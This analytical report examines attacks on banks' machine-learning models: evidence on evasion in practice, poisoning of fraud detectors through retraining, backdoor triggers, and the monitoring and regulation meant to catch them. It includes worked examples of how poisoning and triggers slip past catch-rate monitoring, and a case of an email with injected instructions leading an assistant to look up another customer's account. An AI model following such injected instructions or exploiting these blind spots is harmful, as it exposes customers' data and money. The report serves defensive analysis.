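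Banks that open accounts through a phone app rely on similar identity checks. In iProov's scenario, the attacker also replaces the camera feed with other video, so the technique is relevant to these banks. But the scenario was a vendor's demonstration with no victim or loss, so it cannot show how often criminals get past such checks.

Reports of financial losses from prompt injection also need care. Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security testing, says that simple prompts have caused losses of over $100,000, and gives unauthorised cryptocurrency transfers and fake sales agreements as examples. However, a fake agreement costs a company money only if the company has to honour it. Adversa also attributes 35.3% of all documented AI incidents to prompts. It gives the same percentage for security incidents involving technology companies, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. A share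 of documented incidents also does not show how common such attacks are.

The best-documented thefts from deployed models are probably the distillation campaigns against AI developers. The malicious model files and hijacked software libraries described earlier do not count here, because the attackers behind them used ordinary malware.

### How criminals get past a live detector

Few companies let outsiders study the attacks on their models, but a group from universities and industry obtained such data for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The group first searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients, the slopes that a white-box attacker follows.

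Apruzzese and colleagues asked a well-known security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave low-confidence results for roughly 9,000 pages, which went to human experts for review. The researchers found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, they found tricks known for decades.

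Phishing is a crime for profit, so this is good evidence that criminals cause problems for models without any mathematics. It is weaker evidence that they never use mathematics, because the sample contained only pages close to the detector's decision threshold. If an attacker had pushed a page far past the threshold, the detector would have accepted it with confidence and no expert would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

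Later papers sometimes repeat the finding as if it were new. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detectors, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade such a detector. It adds a plausible reason, that an outsider can neither see the model's parameters nor query it freely. But the cited evidence still covers only the period of the original search.

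*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* suggests that simple evasion is part of ordinary crime, while sophisticated evasion is rare. A thief can evade a fraud model without computing gradients, by trying smaller and smaller payments until one goes through. A phisher can likewise evade a phishing detector by redrawing a logo until it goes undetected.

Real systems are also harder to probe than the models in most experiments. Facebook's spam detection, another of the group's case studies, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The result depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer cannot easily tell why an attempt failed.

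The third case study was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers normally rank attacks by number of queries, but because a criminal's time costs money, the third-placed team may have had the better attack.

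Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences held from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 were about attacks on machine learning, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

### Do outsiders have the access that researchers assume?

In 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access in their systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). 4.1% described access that would allow a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for a black-box one. Outsiders could access training data in 6.6% of cases, though many of the other companies took some of their data from public sources, where an attacker might tamper with it.

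The number of permitted queries also differed from what researchers assume.

| Queries open to outsiders | Black-box evasion papers assuming this number | Participants reporting it |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 11 | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

The mismatch is smaller than it appears in the table, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where queries are unlimited. About 29% of the participants reported query limits of at least 100. For poisoning, 13 of 16 papers assumed that the attacker changes between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of the participants drew that much of their data from public sources, while up to 30.3% drew more. Earlier experiments also showed that some attacks need to change far less of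 the data.

These figures may understate access to a bank's models. The questionnaire counted both a company's clients and its employees as insiders, and a card thief acts as a client. Only 4.8% of participants, about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance.

### What companies say has happened to them

An earlier anonymous survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 practitioners directly about attacks, and 24 of them (17.3%) said that somebody or something had circumvented their AI systems. Nine of the 24 gave no description or one too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described other security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

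The remaining five (3.6% of the sample) fitted one of the attack classes in this field. Three were cases of evasion. In one, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, though the participants doubted that this was deliberate. One of the two poisoning cases was vague. In the other, a partner firm's employees delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them.

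Only the job seekers and the labellers clearly acted on purpose, and neither group was stealing money. However, some attacks came up in answers about a different type of attack. When asked about membership inference, one participant described a simple form of evasion, in which users tested which comments set off a spam filter and shared the results so that others could get past it. The sample included about seven people from finance and insurance, too few to estimate how often banks are attacked.

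Breach surveys report much larger numbers. IBM (2025) found that 13% of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reports a sample of 600 organisations, so 13% is about 78. The next edition, IBM (2026), covered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 and found a share of more than 20% among 602 organisations.

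IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach of some kind. If one company in ten has a breach in a given year, the 20% of breached companies that had a breach of an AI application are only 2% of all companies. The rise from 13% may also reflect wider use of AI, since a company without AI applications cannot have a breach of one.

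A breach of an AI application can happen without an attack on the model's decisions or training. The most common causes in IBM's 2026 study were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). If each breach had only one cause, at least half began in the software around the model. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, an article on the 2025 edition of the study, describes evasion attacks as rare but potentially very damaging.

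Companies may also label attacks imprecisely. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of an "AI model inversion attack" at $6 million. Strictly defined, model inversion does not recover stored records, so some companies may be using the term for any leak of training data.

IBM sells security products, although a separate research firm, the Ponemon Institute, carried out the study. The study's headline finding that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled" refers to attackers' use of AI for deepfakes and malware, so it should not be added to the 20%.

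### Rare, unnoticed or unreported?

Attacks on models may be rare because criminals have easier options. Raff and colleagues point out that anyone who can break into a hospital's network and alter a scan to mislead a model could change the patient's record instead. Malware authors can get past antivirus programs with ready-made tools that disguise a file. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not yet pay for robust models, and support this with a short calculation.

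Let A be an ordinary model's accuracy on inputs that are not attacks, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. Suppose every attack causes the ordinary model to make an error, while a robust model has the same error rate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth using when its accuracy is less than A × p below A. With A = 95% and p = 1%, its accuracy can be up to 0.95 percentage points lower, before counting the extra cost of training.

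But a successful attacker often costs a bank more than an honest customer whom the model misjudged. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as another error, the permitted loss becomes

A × p × k / (1 − p + p × k).

For k = 10, this is 8.7 points if one input in a hundred is an attack, and less than 0.1 points if one in ten thousand is. A bank therefore can't decide whether to use a robust model without a rough estimate of p. Raff and colleagues make an exception for banks, which attackers target continuously because the rewards are high.

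Attacks may also go unnoticed. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) reports, from interviews with 28 organisations, that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models or respond to them. A cardholder will eventually complain about a stolen-card payment, so the bank learns of the loss even if it never learns the method. Nobody complains when a partner firm copies the fraud model or finds out whose records were used to train it. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weaker evidence that extraction and membership inference are rare than that evasion is rare.

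Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. A company that publishes an attack may have to reveal details of a confidential model, and it alerts other attackers to the weakness. Only one of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared accepted anonymous reports. Mandatory reporting may not help much. The EU's AI Act bases reporting on an incident's harm and impact, not its security-related origin, and none of the 29 fields in the OECD's scheme for describing incidents concerns the attacker.

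Unwillingness to report attacks is unlikely to explain the small numbers on its own, however. The 139 practitioners answered anonymously, yet only five described anything resembling an attack on a model when asked about circumventions, and only a few others mentioned one elsewhere in the questionnaire. The phishing data suggest that simple evasion is common but that companies record it as fraud or spam. Sophisticated evasion was probably rare in 2022 because simple tricks still worked, but that could change if AI tools make the sophisticated methods take as little effort as the simple ones. It is unclear from the evidence whether extraction and privacy attacks went unnoticed or did not happen.

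Better data could distinguish between the three explanations. Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of a model's decisions to put an upper bound on p. If a bank thoroughly investigates 3,000 randomly chosen approvals and finds no attack, p is probably below 0.1%. Investigators would also have to examine the attempts before each payment, because a single payment does not show whether someone was searching for the limit.

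A bank could estimate how many attacks it misses by having its own staff attack its model without warning the people who monitor it. If the monitors notice 5 of 50 test attacks and find 3 real ones in the same period, the true number of real attacks is perhaps 30, provided they are about as hard to notice as the tests. A supervisor could collect confidential reports from banks and compare them with the public record. If there were 60 confidential reports and 6 public ones, about nine in ten known attacks would be staying private. Banks would need to report whether the attacker manipulated the model's data, inputs or answers, or only broke into the software around it.

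## Why do models in financial institutions need continuous oversight?

Boukherouaa and colleagues demand constant oversight of financial models because the models are complex and a failure could do serious harm. These reasons don't explain why the oversight has to be constant. Bridges are also complex and dangerous when they fail, but engineers inspect them only at intervals.

Criminals adapt to a bank's fraud model, and honest customers change their habits. Retraining exposes the model to new data, including data that criminals produced. A wrong approval looks like a right one at the time, and the bank discovers the mistake weeks or months later, if at all. Many banks also depend on the same few suppliers, so one fault can affect them all at once. Where these conditions hold, a test before release soon goes out of date, and losses grow with every day that a fault stays hidden.

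### Drift or attack?

In the IMF paper's pandemic example, relief measures let people without an income keep a clean payment record, so a good record became a less reliable sign that a borrower would repay. If X stands for the features and y for the outcome, the pandemic changed P(y | X), the chance of default for a borrower with a given record, even though nobody had attacked the models.

An attack can look like drift. If loan applicants learn which answers raise their scores and change theirs to match, scores improve while defaults rise. Institutions usually respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data, but if an attacker has tampered with those data, retraining makes the problem worse.

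When the data a model sees starts to drift, the timing and spread of the change can help a bank judge whether an attack is the cause. An event like the pandemic has a known date and affects many customers and lenders at once. An attack is more likely to involve a few accounts or merchants, and it may follow the bank's own changes, for instance if frauds move to just below a new limit within days. In fraud detection, though, criminals cause much of the drift themselves. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls this adversarial drift and adds that fraudsters sometimes retry old methods to check whether the system still catches them, so the return of an old pattern may be a test.

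The bank also has to make this diagnosis with old outcome data. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days after a decision, and consumer credit labels after 12 to 36 months. Until then, a bank can only detect changes in the distribution of its inputs, P(X). A lender that monitored its inputs during the pandemic could have noticed that payment records were improving, but not that a good record had become less predictive of repayment. Input monitoring can also miss a thief who imitates ordinary payments, because the imitation hardly changes the inputs.

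### A model that learns from its own approvals

When a bank refuses a payment, an investigator may find out whether it was fraudulent. But the bank usually learns that an approved payment was fraudulent only if the customer complains, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their card statements. Frauds that nobody reports enter the training data as legitimate payments.

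Suppose 12% of payments of a certain kind are fraudulent. A bank refuses any payment to which its model gives a fraud probability above 10%, so it refuses all of these, and its investigators check each one. Out of 1,000 such payments, they find 120 frauds, and the model learns the correct rate of 12%. An attacker then makes 250 legitimate payments of the same kind. Investigators correctly clear them, and the recorded fraud rate falls to 120/1,250, or 9.6%. Once the model is retrained on these records, the bank approves all payments of this kind.

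The attacker can then stop. Investigators no longer check these payments, and if customers report only 70% of the frauds, the bank records fraud in 8.4% of the payments. If the bank retrains only on recent data, the model will keep approving these payments, and no later retraining will correct the error.

Retraining "opens up an attack surface", according to *Curie* (2016). The paper describes systems that retrain at fixed intervals and others that retrain when their performance falls below a threshold. An attacker who can lower the performance of a threshold-based system can also influence when it retrains.

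Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), simulated an attack of this type. They added synthetic frauds to about 470,000 real transfers from an Italian bank and trained six fraud detectors. The simulated attacker controlled 30 customers' accounts, imitated their spending, and tested each transfer on a substitute model before sending it. Any fraud that the bank's detector missed went into its training data as legitimate. After each retraining, the attacker tried to steal more.

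An attacker with little or no inside knowledge stole an average of €42,000 to €388,000 in two months, depending on the detector and the strategy. The detectors eventually flagged a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims. An attacker who knew everything about the detector was never caught and stole up to €1.03 million.

A real bank would probably lose less. In the simulation, a victim was safe only once the detector flagged a fraud, whereas some real customers would notice the missing money and complain. The attacker also needed real bank data to train the substitute model, which Paladini and colleagues concede is hard to get. Retraining may not explain all of the losses, because the detectors compared each transfer with the customer's history, which came to include missed frauds. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference in most tests, though it nearly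 doubled the losses when a fully informed attacker targeted the neural network.

In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) doubt that poisoning is practical, because payment systems process so many transactions that even numerous fraudsters working together would struggle to inject enough to affect training. But in the Italian simulation, the attackers without full knowledge injected only about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions. The argument and this result can both be right, because changing how a model treats 30 customers takes far less data than changing how it treats everyone.

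### What the daily catch can reveal

Crude poisoning shows up quickly in a bank's accuracy figures. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an experiment in which flipping 5% of the labels reduced a model's detection rate for insurance fraud from 88% to 47%. A backdoor is much harder to notice. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies backdoors in models that process sequences such as bank transactions.

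Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds a day and the model catches each with a probability of 0.9. It catches 900 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. If 10 of the 1,000 frauds carry a trigger and always get past the model, the expected number caught falls to 0.9 × 990 = 891. The shortfall of 9 is smaller than one standard deviation, so it would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single day's count.

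Over N days, the expected shortfall grows to 9N, but the standard deviation grows to 9.5√N. If the bank raises an alarm at three standard deviations, the expected shortfall reaches that level when 9N = 3 × 9.5√N, or after about 10 days. With one triggered fraud a day, the daily shortfall is 0.9, and the same calculation gives about 1,000 days. The last column of the table assumes that each triggered fraud costs the bank $180.

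| Triggered frauds per day | Expected daily catch | Days until the signal | Stolen by then |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 891.0 | 10 | $18,000 |
| 3 | 897.3 | 111 | $60,000 |
| 1 | 899.1 | 1,000 | $180,000 |

A patient attacker can therefore steal more before this check detects the fraud. The waits in the table are also optimistic, because the bank has only about an even chance of an alarm by the day shown. At ten frauds a day, it takes about 28 days to reach a 98% chance. Lowering the alarm threshold to two standard deviations would shorten the expected wait from ten days to between four and five, but raise the false-alarm rate from about one check in 740 to one in 44.

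The calculation also assumes that labels are prompt and complete and that there is no drift. With a label delay of 30 to 180 days, the 10 days become 40 to 190. If nobody reports the triggered frauds, the bank counts 990 frauds and 891 catches, a catch rate of exactly 90%, so the rate does not reveal the backdoor. If drift lowers the catch rate from 90% to 89.1%, the expected number of catches is also 891, even without a backdoor.

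The bank can detect the problem sooner by breaking the figures down by string, merchant and country. Suppose all the triggered payments have the same string in the merchant reference. Once customers have reported ten of them, the bank will have ten frauds and no catches on record for that string. If the model normally catches 90% of frauds, the chance of it missing ten in a row is one in ten billion. Even if the bank searched a million strings, merchants and countries, it would be unlikely to find such a group by chance. With one triggered fraud a day, this takes ten days instead of 1,000, plus the label delay in both cases.

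Real errors are not independent, so the bank would also find some groups with many misses that no attacker caused. The search fails if customers do not report the frauds, or if the trigger is a combination of fields that the bank never examines.

### Checks that do not wait for complaints

A bank can monitor a model's inputs without labels by training a second model to distinguish last week's payments from this week's. If the second model does no better than guessing, the inputs have probably not changed much. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) measures changes in the inputs of Belgian card transactions because banks otherwise tend to notice drift only when errors increase. But this check will also react to seasonal changes such as Christmas shopping, and ten payments containing an attacker's trigger among a million will hardly affect it.

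A bank monitors queries to find people who are testing the model. A thief who searches for the payment limit by repeatedly halving the range leaves a recognisable series of amounts, such as $500, $750 and $625. Lunghi and colleagues warn that fraudsters with many stolen cards can spread their tests across the cards and accept that the bank will block some of them. If a thief runs ten tests on ten cards, no card has more than one refusal. The bank therefore has to connect the attempts through something they share, such as a device, a merchant or the series of amounts.

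Planted test cases are known frauds that the bank sends through its own system. Suppose the model catches 900 of a fixed set of 1,000 before retraining and 890 afterwards. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, this difference is not random noise, and an analyst can examine the cases whose results changed. On the day of the retraining, this check could detect the attack with 250 honest payments. But the set cannot include a trigger nobody knows about, and the bank has to update it as fraud changes. The bank also has to keep the cases out of the training data, or the model may learn the answers.

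A challenger model is a second model that scores the same payments, so that staff can investigate disagreements. If it catches nine of the ten triggered frauds each day but disagrees with the main model on 5,000 of a million payments, staff who check 100 random disagreements a day will find a triggered fraud about every five or six days. However, a challenger trained on the same poisoned data may have the same backdoor, and attacks often transfer between models. In simulations by Paladini and colleagues, 49% to 83% of the frauds that passed the attacker's substitute model also passed the bank's detector, even though the two had learned from different data. A challenger would therefore catch some of the frauds that the main model missed, but perhaps fewer than half.

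The bank can also check the data before it retrains the model. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) proposes removing examples that look unusual. Paladini and colleagues tested this approach with two detection methods and found no consistent benefit, because their attacker's frauds imitated the customers' normal behaviour.

Recording where each label came from may be more useful. An investigator's confirmation of a payment is much stronger evidence than the absence of complaints so far. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combines a classifier trained on investigators' feedback with another trained on delayed labels. The feedback classifier is meant to help the system adapt to drift, but a bank could also compare the two classifiers for signs of tampering.

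Investigators' feedback comes from payments that raised an alert, so it does not correct errors among approved payments. To correct those errors, the bank has to investigate a random sample of approved payments. In the earlier example, complaints suggest that 84 of every 1,000 payments are fraudulent. If investigators check 1,000 of these payments, they will find about 120 frauds, give or take 10, which is enough to reveal the error. If they check only 100, they will find about 12, give or take 3, which is too imprecise to reveal it.

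Decision logs help a bank investigate an attack once somebody has found it. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that financial institutions ask whether they log and review anomalies and track where their data come from. If the bank has stored every payment's inputs, score and model version, it can search for the trigger string and find the other frauds. If it has also kept each version's training data, it can work out when the string first appeared and which versions to distrust.

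The bank can then roll back to an earlier version, though an older model was trained on less data about recent fraud. If it catches 88% of 1,000 frauds a day instead of 90%, the 20 extra misses, at $180 each, cost $3,600 a day, twice what ten triggered frauds cost. Once the bank knows the string, a simple rule that sends payments containing it to an investigator may be a better temporary solution.

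### What human reviewers can add

Human review is often limited to the payments a model flags. This helps customers whose payments the model wrongly refused, but it misses frauds the model approved.

There may also be too many alarms to check. The six detectors in the Italian study caught more than 90% of ordinary frauds, but 79% to 88% of the transfers they flagged were legitimate. Paladini and colleagues chose settings that produce many false alarms to avoid missing frauds. If a bank handles a million legitimate payments and 1,000 frauds a day, a detector that flags 5% of the legitimate payments and 90% of the frauds produces 50,900 alarms, of which 900 are real. If an investigator can check 100 a day, the bank needs 509 investigators. In practice, it would have to flag fewer payments or leave most alarms unchecked.

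A reviewer may not recognise an attack, because a fraudulent payment that closely imitates a legitimate one contains nothing suspicious. The reviewer therefore needs information that the model lacks, for example from calling the customer. The G7 Cyber Expert Group warns that weak human oversight may delay the detection of incidents. This is plausible, but the group's short statement cites no evidence on how well reviewers perform. Reviewers' time is probably better spent checking randomly selected approvals, cases where models disagree and groups with unusual misses than working through many similar alarms. They also need the authority to stop or replace the model when they find a problem.

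### When many banks use the same supplier

Small banks often buy their fraud detection systems. In interviews for the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector* (2024), many institutions of all sizes said they used outside suppliers for at least some of their anti-fraud or cybersecurity AI systems, and many added that these suppliers relied on suppliers of their own. A bank may therefore not know who trained the model it uses.

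Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance per year of using a corrupted model. If they use unrelated models, the chance that at least two have a corrupted one in the same year is about 0.4%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If they all use the same model, the chance that all ten are affected is 1%. The average number of affected banks is 0.1 per year in both cases, but the shared model makes a simultaneous failure much more likely.

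Boukherouaa and colleagues warn that a concentrated market could create single points of failure and make banks' risk assessments and credit decisions more alike. The second problem can arise without an attacker, because if ten lenders use the same credit model and it handles a relief programme incorrectly, they all make the same mistake. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise counts reliance on common data and methods as a source of aggregate risk, though it addresses the models within one bank. The G7 group points out that the damage from a supplier's failure also depends on how easily banks can switch to an alternative.

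Banks could detect attacks on a shared model faster by pooling their figures. Suppose ten banks each have 1,000 frauds a day, and one of those frauds at each bank carries the trigger. Each bank alone needs about 1,000 days to get a three-standard-deviation signal. Together they have 10,000 frauds a day, with a daily standard deviation of 30 and an expected shortfall of 9, so they need about 100 days. The supplier could do this calculation if the banks sent it their results. But the U.S. Department of the Treasury found that financial firms share little fraud data with one another, and sharing it raises privacy concerns.

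### Is continuous oversight worth the money?

Continuous oversight cannot certify that a model has no backdoor, and all the checks described here can miss other attacks too. Oversight also costs money, and attacks on models may be too rare to justify it. Representatives of most institutions the Treasury interviewed said that successful attacks so far had mainly involved deceiving people and faking identities. Ten triggered frauds a day would cost the bank $657,000 in a year if nobody noticed. Monitoring that revealed them after 40 days would limit the loss to $72,000, saving $585,000. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such an attack is. If the chance is 1% a year, the expected saving is $5,850, far less than an analyst's salary. If it is 20%, the expected saving is $117,000, which might pay for an analyst.

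Monitoring is easier to justify because it can also detect drift. If drift lowers the model's catch rate by one percentage point, the bank misses ten more frauds a day and loses $1,800, the same amount it would lose to the ten triggered frauds. Drift happens regularly, so a bank that monitors for it already pays for much of what it needs to detect attacks.

Changing the model itself is harder to justify, because defences often make it less accurate. Paladini and colleagues strengthened their detectors by adding artificial frauds, made from real transfers, to the training data. Against an attacker with no knowledge of the system, this reduced the average amount stolen by 6% to 99%, depending on the detector, but it also increased false positives by 13% to 83%. If a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 honest payments a day and each refusal costs it $20, such an increase would cost about $2,700 to $16,500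 a day, more than the ten triggered frauds.

The best reply to the objection about certification is that oversight can limit how long an attack lasts and how much it costs. A bank that runs unannounced test attacks can measure how many days its staff take to notice them. The bank can also limit its losses from attacks it never detects. For example, it could call the customer before approving any payment above $300 to a new merchant, whatever the model's score. Ten triggered frauds a day at new merchants would then cost the bank at most $3,000 a day, as long as customers answer truthfully and the thief cannot intercept the calls.

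## What do financial supervisors ask banks to do?

In 2026, US bank regulators issued texts on models and AI. None of those discussed below requires a bank to attack its own fraud model, investigate random approvals or call customers before large payments. European law requires protection against attacks on credit models but exempts models that detect fraud.

Each text should be judged mainly on whether it makes a bank prepare for someone who wants the model to fail, or only for a model that performs badly. In the previous section's example, an attacker made 250 honest payments, and investigators correctly cleared all of them. A bank that only reviewed its model's past performance would find correct labels and a model that fits them, while one that had to consider attackers might ask who could profit from those payments. What a supervisor can do to a bank that ignores the text also matters.

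### Model risk guidance without an attacker

Large US banks used to manage their models under SR 11-7, a supervisory letter issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew several related documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

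The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition includes the bank's fraud model but not fixed rules, so the guidance does not cover the payment software that caps refunds, even though such a cap is one of the best protections against an email containing injected instructions. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, including the letter-reading assistant, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything outside the guidance.

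In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies describe monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected when products, exposures, activities, clients, markets or the relevance of the data change. They do not mention criminals who adapt to the model. A bank could treat these criminals as part of a change in its clients, but the guidance does not prompt it to. The agencies also suggest out-of-sample tests, which use data left out of training, and out-of-time tests, which use data from another period. Neither kind of test uses payments that somebody designed to fool the new model.

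The agencies' suggested remedies could help an attacker. If a model's performance deteriorates, they suggest adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. Retraining on recent data is a suitable response to drift but makes poisoning worse, and the guidance contains no instruction to find out which one caused the deterioration.

A bank could still use parts of the guidance to prepare for attacks. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", in which independent experts criticise a model throughout its lifecycle and have enough influence to get it changed. These experts could attack the model as part of their review. An inventory of models could help the bank find every model trained on a corrupted dataset. The agencies also want banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an auditor who can only query a model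 may be unable to find a backdoor in it.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. For example, an examiner can object if a bank puts itself at risk by neglecting its fraud model.

### What the OCC tells its examiners

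On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners that addresses generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, so the title does not refer to machines that are smarter than people.

This framework's cybersecurity part lists prompt injection, data and model poisoning, model extraction and leaks of sensitive information, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Other parts are also relevant to attacks, even where they don't mention attackers.

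Data governance covers where data come from, how good they are and who can access them. As summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it also covers data the system creates, such as prompts, outputs, logs and feedback. This matters when a bank retrains a model on the results of the model's decisions, because an attacker can influence those results.

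The part on performance monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A backdoor can be such an event, because it may let through a few frauds a day without visibly changing the average.

The testing in the OCC's framework includes adversarial tests and red teams, which are groups that play the attacker, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The OCC also recognises that validating a system once before release may not be enough if its outputs vary or its supplier keeps changing it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). A supplier's changes can invalidate a bank's attack tests, since one model can be far easier to attack than another from the same supplier. The OCC therefore suggests that banks consider whether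 their contracts require notice of such changes.

The OCC also wants examiners to consider both how sophisticated a system is and what it can do. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The bank's letter-reading assistant becomes more dangerous with each new ability, even if the model does not change. Greenberg Traurig lists controls that limit the damage an agent can do, including minimal permissions, rate limits and a way to shut it down.

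A bank can also use the assistant's stated purpose to recognise an attack. The OCC suggests that banks define in testable terms what a system may do, and treat anything else it does as a possible control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes this suggestion in detail. Suppose instructions injected through an email make the assistant look up a second customer's account before it writes a polite reply. A clerk who reads only the reply would notice nothing wrong, but the look-up would violate a rule that the assistant may access only the sender's account.

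The framework's main weakness is its scope. The OCC calls it "more applicable to generative and agentic SI" and refers banks to the April guidance for other models. The framework names attacks that an examiner can ask about when reviewing the letter-reading assistant. An examiner reviewing the fraud model has mainly the April guidance, which names no attacks, even though criminals have a reason to evade that model every day. Examiners may still ask about attacks on the fraud model, because the framework lists fraud detection among the uses it covers, but they have to connect the attacks to the model themselves.

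The framework does not require banks to do anything, and the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown notes that most of the framework's language concerns what a bank "may" or "could" do. Examiners can raise concerns about weak controls. But according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a departure from the framework is not by itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank correct a problem. State supervisors have a separate framework, which their national association published in September 2026. Steptoe describes it as a risk-based approach for state examiners.

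### Voluntary lists of controls

The U.S. Department of the Treasury warned in 2024 that data poisoning, data leaks and attacks on data integrity can happen at any stage of AI development. In February 2026 it released two tools to help banks adopt AI safely, the first of six planned resources. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that they include a matrix of 230 control objectives for the AI lifecycle. A long list can help a bank find controls it has forgotten, but its length does not show how many of the objectives would stop an attacker. A bank could meet objectives about documentation and bias without testing whether a thief can get past its fraud model.

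The G7 Cyber Expert Group's 2025 statement covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. It lists questions for institutions to consider but sets no regulatory expectations.

Many banks will probably encounter these ideas through a checklist they already use. Nearly 50 financial institutions use a profile from the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, that condenses more than 2,500 regulatory expectations into one set, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*. The article also covers NIST's draft profile for AI and quotes a 2022 MITRE warning that AI-based attack vectors often "fall through the cracks" between cybersecurity and risk frameworks. It links this warning to NIST's section on attacks carried out with AI, but if MITRE meant attacks on models, NIST's section on securing AI systems would be a better match. A bank that confuses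 the two kinds of attack could buy better defences against phishing and wrongly believe it has protected its fraud model.

### Binding law in Europe

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article also covers systems that keep learning after release, because their biased outputs could influence their later inputs.

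High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The Act expressly exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from the credit category, which also doesn't cover models that score only companies. The biometric category excludes face checks that only confirm that customers are who they claim to be. These exemptions reflect the Act's purpose of protecting people's safety and fundamental rights, since a wrongly refused loan can do more lasting harm to an applicant than a wrongly refused card payment. But they leave out fraud detection and face checks, two of the systems that criminals have the strongest reasons to attack.

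A bank that develops its own credit model for individuals and uses it under its own name has to meet Article 15 as the model's provider. If it buys the model, most of this duty falls on the supplier, while the bank has to follow the instructions, monitor the model and keep its logs. The fine for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million.

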